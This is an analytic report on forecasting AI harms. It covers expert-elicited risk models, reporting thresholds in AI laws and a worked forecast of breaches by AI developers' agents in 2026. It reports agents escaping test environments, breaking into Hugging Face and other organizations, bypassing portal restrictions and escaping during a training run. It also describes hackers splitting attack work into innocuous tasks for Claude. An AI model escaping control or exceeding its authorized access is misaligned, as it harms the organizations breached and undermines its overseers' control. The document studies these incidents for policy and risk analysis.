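($100,000 + 4 × $400,000 + $1,900,000) / 6 = $600,000

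Multiplying the experts' best guesses would underestimate the loss, because the average here is 1.5 times the best guess. If the numbers of groups and attempts were skewed in the same way, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4.

A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the factors, taking all of them from a single expert in each run. If one expert thinks AI leaves three factors unchanged and another thinks it multiplies each by four, their combined estimates are 1 and 64 times the baseline, which average 32.5. Averaging each factor across the experts before multiplying would give 2.5³, or about 15.6.

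The ransomware model needed 50 estimates from each expert, and nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached agreed to take part. For the other eight models, the researchers had a language model play five experts, and one human expert reviewed the results.

When the team compared the language model's estimates with the human ones on the ransomware model, its probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. If its estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were all 70 percent too low, multiplying them would give 0.3³, or 2.7 percent, of the correct total. The humans did predict a much larger increase in total risk than the language model, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

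The AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine models and lowered it in the other two, which covered large-company ransomware and government espionage. The language model's explanation for the lower losses was that AI tools could hinder attackers, but its ranges were also narrower than the baseline ranges. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same, so part of the apparent reduction came from the method.

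### Steps that depend on each other

Steps in an attack are related, much like two generators that can fail from the same cause. Suppose that an attacker has an 80 percent chance at each of three steps against a poorly defended company and 20 percent against a well-defended one, and that half of companies are of each kind. The average chance at each step is 50 percent. Treating the steps as independent gives 0.5³, or 12.5 percent, but the true chance of completing all three is

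(0.8³ + 0.2³) / 2 = 26%

Murray and colleagues asked experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one, so they did not assume that the steps are independent. They argued that this was enough because an attack needs every step. In the example, an expert who thinks only about the previous step would answer 50, 68 and 68 percent, for a total of 23 percent. To reach 26 percent, the expert has to remember at the third step that both earlier ones succeeded, and answer 76 percent. The shortcut therefore removes most of the error here, but its accuracy depends on how experts interpret the question.

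The other factors are a bigger problem because, once the expert and the AI's ability are fixed, the simulation draws the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage separately. In reality, profitable attacks attract more criminals, and heavy losses make companies spend more on defense. SaferAI's modelers acknowledge this limitation, but adding these relationships would require experts to estimate them, and poor estimates might not improve the model.

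*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests that regulators could eventually compare the results of such models with a maximum tolerable risk. That would require trustworthy totals, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. They present their results as illustrations that experts can use to identify disagreements.

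### Should governments use these probabilities?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a forecast has to be able to explain the forecast to them. Car insurers can point to past accidents of similar drivers, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable set of past events for extinction caused by AI, since neither animal extinctions nor the industrial revolution shows whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids partly from physics, but there is no such theory for AI.

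That leaves subjective judgment, which is hard to test on rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 percent chance, and none of them happens. The probability of that result is 37 percent if the forecaster is right and 90 percent if the true chance of each disaster is 0.1 percent. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 such questions without a disaster to reject the 1 percent estimate at the 95 percent confidence level.

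When they republished the essay in 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that they object only to forecasts of existential risk. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and considers it extremely valuable. Their argument therefore applies to the 20 percent and 0.12 percent forecasts, but much less to forecasts of ransomware losses, for which past crimes provide some data.

A common reply is that a government cannot avoid the question, because every decision implies some probability. Break-even analysis shows what that probability is. A catastrophe that killed 10 percent of the world's population would cause about 800 million deaths, worth $9.4 quadrillion at the FAA's value per life. (That value comes from small risks to individuals, so using it here is a stretch.) If a rule costs $2 billion a year and prevents 1 percent of such catastrophes, it breaks even when one would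 otherwise happen every

0.01 × $9.4 quadrillion / $2 billion = 47,000 years

A government that rejects the rule on cost grounds is acting as if the catastrophe were too rare to justify it. The experts' forecasts to 2030 correspond to one catastrophe in about 5,600 years if AI progress is slow and one in 450 years if it is rapid. Either rate would justify the rule, so on these figures the government wouldn't need to know how fast AI will progress.

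But the 1 percent is also a guess. If the rule prevented only 0.1 percent of catastrophes, the break-even interval would be 4,700 years, and the rule would pass with rapid progress but fail with slow progress. Refusing to give a probability doesn't make a decision neutral, but that reply doesn't meet the demand for an explanation. People who bear the cost can still ask why they should accept the forecast or the rule's assumed effectiveness.

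The same question arises when forecasts of smaller catastrophes trigger regulation. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable and require action. But Saeri and colleagues describe 10 percent as a reference level for comparing risks, and note that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks from one side of that level to the other. Their figures are better suited to deciding which risks to investigate first than to triggering a legal duty.

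### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Many of the AI forecasts that can already be checked were too low. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. AISI's prediction about its hardest hacking test and the hackathon team's forecasts of recorded AI incidents were also too low.

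These were forecasts of abilities and incident counts, and people who underestimate AI's abilities may still overestimate its harm. But the institute's panel expects more danger if progress is rapid. If the right probability of rapid progress were 60 percent instead of 20, the chance of a global catastrophe by 2050 in the earlier calculation would rise from 1.8 to 3.4 percent.

Panels can also revise their answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes the panel's first new answers to a question from its first survey, conducted in the summer of 2025. Revisions show how forecasters respond to news, but nobody can judge their accuracy until the outcome is known.

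Even after the fact, it can be unclear whether a forecast event happened. In the 2026 risk survey, experts and superforecasters gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the suspension because both models had already been released.

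Cybercrime will provide an early test of expert forecasts against actual harm. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27 percent a year. For 2031, the median expert expects $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, or growth of 14 or 22 percent a year. Both rates are lower than the recent 27 percent, which would bring losses to about $87 billion by 2031 if it continued.

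The experts' forecasts for 2026 are $25 billion and $31 billion, and the recent trend gives about $27 billion. A total anywhere in that range would be compatible with all three, so the 2026 figure alone will be little help in judging between them.

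## AI rules: what their assessments count, and a bounded forecast worked through

Impact assessments of AI rules have mostly estimated the cost of compliance. No known government impact assessment forecasts AI incidents the way PHMSA forecast derailments, although a supporting study may contain such a forecast.

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system, which it valued at about €170,000. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, lending and running critical infrastructure. The Commission described the harm the law would prevent mainly in words. If a serious failure cost €1 million, the requirements would pay for themselves by preventing one failure for every 150 or so systems, but without an estimate of how many systems would fail, we can't judge whether that is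 realistic.

California's privacy agency assessed its rules on automated decisions as part of a package that also included cybersecurity audits. The agency estimated a dollar benefit from the audits, which it expected to reduce losses from cybercrime, but this estimate did not include any benefit from preventing bad automated decisions.

The UK, Australian and US federal governments have no known forecasts of AI incidents either. Major AI companies signed an agreement with the White House to develop AI responsibly, but it is nonbinding, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), so no agency had to weigh its costs and benefits. Legislators could pass the main US laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, without estimating a baseline because the duty to analyze costs and benefits falls on agencies that write rules.

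### What companies have to report

The laws do define how bad an incident has to be before a company must report it:

| Law | Incidents that companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident; some smaller harms from stolen or uncontrolled models; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
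| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |

The EU has postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. No company report under any of these laws is known to be public. California's emergency services office is due to start publishing anonymous summaries in 2027.

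These thresholds will produce little data for forecasters. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that both SB 53 and the AI Act mostly require reports only after harm has happened. SB 53's clause on deceptive models is the only one they found that clearly applies when no harm has occurred. None of the AI agent breaches disclosed in 2026 is known to have injured anyone or cost $1 billion, so SB 53 would probably not have required a report on any of them unless that clause applied.

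Gomez and colleagues also wrote eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response, and tried them on ten cases. Five qualified for a full response and two for an alert. The other three, including an alleged plot to make the poison ricin, qualified for neither. Two of the five qualified only because the researchers grouped many small harms with a common cause. One of these cases was the sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. SB 53 applies to single incidents and has no rule for adding them up.

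The researchers chose both the criteria and the cases, so the exercise can reveal gaps but not how often incidents go unreported. As an alternative, they point to the EU's rules for financial firms, which use thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, an outage of more than 24 hours or a loss of more than €100,000. Events of that size happen often enough to count. Derailments did too, so PHMSA could estimate their rate even though the United States had not had a disaster like Lac-Mégantic.

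A draft of the EU's reporting guidelines had a related gap. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) objected that the draft assumed an incident involves one AI system failing on one occasion. They cited a cyberattack in which state-linked hackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks for Anthropic's Claude, so that no single task was clearly reportable. An official count under such guidelines would leave out incidents that build up over many steps or arise from interactions between systems.

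### Agent breaches in 2026

It is possible to forecast a less severe event, one in which an AI developer's agent enters an outside organization's systems without authorization. This table lists the cases disclosed between January and mid-November 2026:

| When it happened | Developer | What became public | Episodes | Organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic | Models breached three organizations during tests | 3 | 3 |
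| June | OpenAI | An agent bypassed restrictions on Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 1 | 1 |
| July 9–13 | OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face and four other platforms | 1 | 5 |
| By August | Meta | At least one breach | 1 | 1 |
| By September | Anthropic | A fourth incident | 1 | 1 |
| By October | Google | At least one breach | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 8 | 12 |

*OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that Anthropic revealed the first three breaches at the end of July. The figure of four other platforms comes from the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), an automated summary of news reports. Google's row is based on a single sentence in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, which mentions breaches of "hundreds of corporate and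 government systems" by agents from all four companies. The article does not list the breaches, so the counts for Meta and Google are minimums.

The number of incidents in the Hugging Face attack depends on the unit used to count them. The company's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Someone could count the attack as 17,600 unauthorized actions, five breached organizations or one episode.

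The table leaves out cases in which the agents did not clearly break in. In one, OpenAI's agents wrote about 17,000 posts on a dormant German programming wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In another, agents leaked ChatGPT users' images by posting them to outside hosts in 53 instances. That case is listed beside the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, the entry for the Hugging Face attack. The table also leaves out the UK AI Security Institute's July tests because the institute, not a developer, ran those agents.

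Other counts are much higher. By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI also sends a notice when it can't tell whether information an agent had accessed was meant to be public, so a notice doesn't necessarily mean that an agent broke in.

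On November 16, California sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases. As IBTimes UK notes, the figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

The sources also disagree about individual cases. The complaint describes access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. TechSpot reports that the confirmed unauthorized access in Australia was limited to the statistics portal.

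### An illustrative forecast for the next twelve months

The following forecast is only an illustration. It covers episodes that happen between December 2026 and November 2027 and become public by the end of that period. The record has eight episodes in 10.5 months:

8 × 12 / 10.5 = 9.1 episodes a year

For a count of eight, the exact 95 percent Poisson interval is 3.45 to 15.76 episodes, or 3.9 to 18.0 a year. An analyst who started the record in April, when the first known breach happened, would estimate 12.8 a year. That would repeat the offshore regulator's mistake in a milder form, because the first event would determine the counting period.

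The next step is to project exposure. The best measure would be the number of agent runs with a possible route to the internet, but developers don't publish it. Two substitutes give similar growth rates. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that weekly American chatbot users rose from 34 million to 243 million in 23 months, a factor of 2.8 a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, a factor of 3.3.

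Both may be poor guides, because at least five of the eight episodes seem to have happened during testing, and a developer can run fewer tests while its sales grow. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company pausing internal training and holding back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The low scenario therefore assumes no growth in activity, and the high scenario uses the factor of 3.3.

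The rate of breaches could stay the same or fall. For a falling rate, the forecast assumes that it halves. That is about as much as the number of seriously objectionable actions fell between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks. With high growth and a constant rate, the calculation is

9.14 × 3.3 × 1 = 30.2 episodes

| Activity | Breach rate | Expected episodes | 95% prediction interval |
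|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | Halves | 4.6 | 1 to 11 |
| No growth | Constant | 9.1 | 2 to 20 |
| Grows 3.3 times | Halves | 15.1 | 5 to 31 |
| Grows 3.3 times | Constant | 30.2 | 12 to 60 |

The prediction intervals use the Jeffreys prior and do not allow for the scenarios themselves being wrong.

To forecast the number of organizations, an analyst can multiply by the average of 1.5 per episode, which gives about 7 to 45. It would be a mistake to use the Poisson formula on the 12 organizations directly, because five of them came from one attack. If episodes are independent but differ in size, the variance of the total is approximately the sum of the squared sizes:

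7 × 1² + 1 × 5² = 32

For 12 independent breaches it would be 12. The standard error is therefore √32, or 5.7, instead of 3.5.

### Which assumption matters most

Combining the lower Poisson limit with the low assumptions gives 2.0 expected episodes, and combining the upper limit with the high ones gives 59. The highest figure is 30 times the lowest. Logarithms show how much each input contributes:

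| Source of uncertainty | Highest value divided by lowest | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Past rate (Poisson interval) | 4.6 | 45% |
| Growth in activity | 3.3 | 35% |
| Future change in the rate | 2.0 | 20% |

The small number of past episodes matters most, which is unusual for a forecast of AI incidents. This holds only if the eight episodes are the right ones to count. The table includes two from OpenAI, but the company reportedly admitted to more than 80 losses of control. If a quarter of those were breaches, OpenAI would have had at least 20 instead of two, and the total would rise from 8 to 26. That would multiply every forecast by 3.25, almost as much as moving from the low to the high growth scenario.

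The Poisson interval also assumes that the episodes were independent. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported a possible common cause. By then the three companies had disclosed five of the episodes in the table. If one weakness at the vendor explains all five, there were only four independent causes in 2026, and the upper limit on the past rate would be more than nine times the lower limit, instead of 4.6 times. If the vendor had also fixed that weakness, more than half of the episodes would reflect a danger that no longer exists.

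A forecast like this can already be used in a break-even analysis. Suppose that a rule costs $200 million a year and prevents half of all episodes. With 9.1 expected episodes, it pays for itself if the average episode costs at least

$200 million / (0.5 × 9.14) = $44 million

The figure is $88 million in the lowest of the four scenarios and $13 million in the highest. Nobody has published the average cost of a breach, but investigating breaches is expensive. OpenAI is using about 7,000 advanced processors to search its records for more cases, which costs over $500,000 a day, according to TechSpot. Ninety days at $500,000 a day would cost $45 million, spread over all the cases OpenAI finds.

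### Catastrophes at the legal threshold

No recorded AI incident is known to have crossed SB 53's catastrophe threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who helped write a study of possible AI-enabled terrorism, told the Harvard Gazette that there had been no major biological or chemical incidents so far, but he saw a credible risk "within months, or a year or two, if not now".

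The record covers only four years if it starts with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Assuming constant activity, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper limit of 3/4, or 0.75, catastrophes a year. At that limit, the chance of at least one in the next year would be 53 percent.

Growth makes the limit much weaker, because most of the past four years had far less activity than the next one will. If activity grows 3.3 times a year and the latest year counts as one unit, the whole record contains

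1 + 1/3.3 + 1/3.3² + 1/3.3³ = 1.42 units

The next year will contain 3.3 units, so the upper limit for that year is

3 / 1.42 × 3.3 = 7.0 catastrophes

Few people would believe such a number, but the clean record can't rule it out. A longer record would hardly help. If activity has always grown by a factor of g each year, then however many years the record covers, the limit for the next year cannot fall below

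3 × (g − 1)

For g = 3.3 this is 6.9. An airline industry that doubled its flying every year would have the same problem. Its limit for the coming year would be three crashes, however many years it had gone without one. The calculation also assumes that a task done by a current model is as dangerous as one done by a 2022 model. If newer models can do more damage, the early years are even weaker evidence of safety.

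Suppose now that a rule costs $200 million a year and would prevent a fifth of catastrophes. The break-even formula gives these frequencies:

| Loss per catastrophe | Catastrophes needed without the rule |
|---|---|
| $590 million (50 deaths at the FAA's value per life) | 1.7 a year |
| $1 billion | 1 a year |
| $20 billion | 1 in 20 years |
| $100 billion | 1 in 100 years |

For catastrophes that only just reach $1 billion, the rule breaks even if there would be one a year. That is more than the limit of 0.75 for constant activity, so in that case the record would count against the rule. With rapid growth the limit is 7.0, and the record doesn't settle whether the rule would pay for itself. The expert panel's median forecast implies about one event in 25 years. At that rate, the rule would pay for itself if the average loss were at least $25 billion.

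### What could prove the forecast wrong

More than 60 breach episodes in the next twelve months would be outside the range of all four scenarios. The chance of no episodes would be 2 percent in the lowest scenario and less in the others. Most totals in between would be hard to interpret. A total of 15, for example, would fit every scenario except the one with no growth and a falling rate.

The starting count will probably rise. OpenAI is searching roughly 50 petabytes of data and has said the review will take months, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Australian authorities learned of the June breach only in September. Outsiders have also found cases that developers kept quiet. The researchers who uncovered the wiki episode saw signs that OpenAI staff had probably learned of it and shut the agents down, according to Fortune (2026). If eight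 more episodes from 2026 are found, the starting rate and the expected number in every scenario will double.

Companies may also report a larger share of episodes. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out a voluntary disclosure policy adopted in September and includes six reports. If the 27 public cases out of 80 are typical, full disclosure would roughly triple the count even if the agents' behavior did not change. An analyst should therefore record when each episode occurred and when it was disclosed, so that a later reader can separate new breaches from old ones just made public.

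New safeguards could make the forecast too high. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the test environment. It also monitors all internal use of models with tools. If other developers do the same and the safeguards work, breaches during testing could fall by much more than half, almost to zero.

Some evidence weighs against such a large improvement. According to California's complaint, on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened security, an agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run allegedly continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

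A new model could also raise the breach rate, which the four scenarios don't account for. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, unrequested attacks were 4.6 times as common with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the breach rate rose by the same factor, the expected number of breaches would be 42 without growth in activity and about 140 with it.

The forecast would not count breaches by an agent that a criminal builds from a model anyone can download, because that agent is no longer the developer's. Casper estimates that downloadable models lag about six months behind the best closed ones, and expects some to match the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026.
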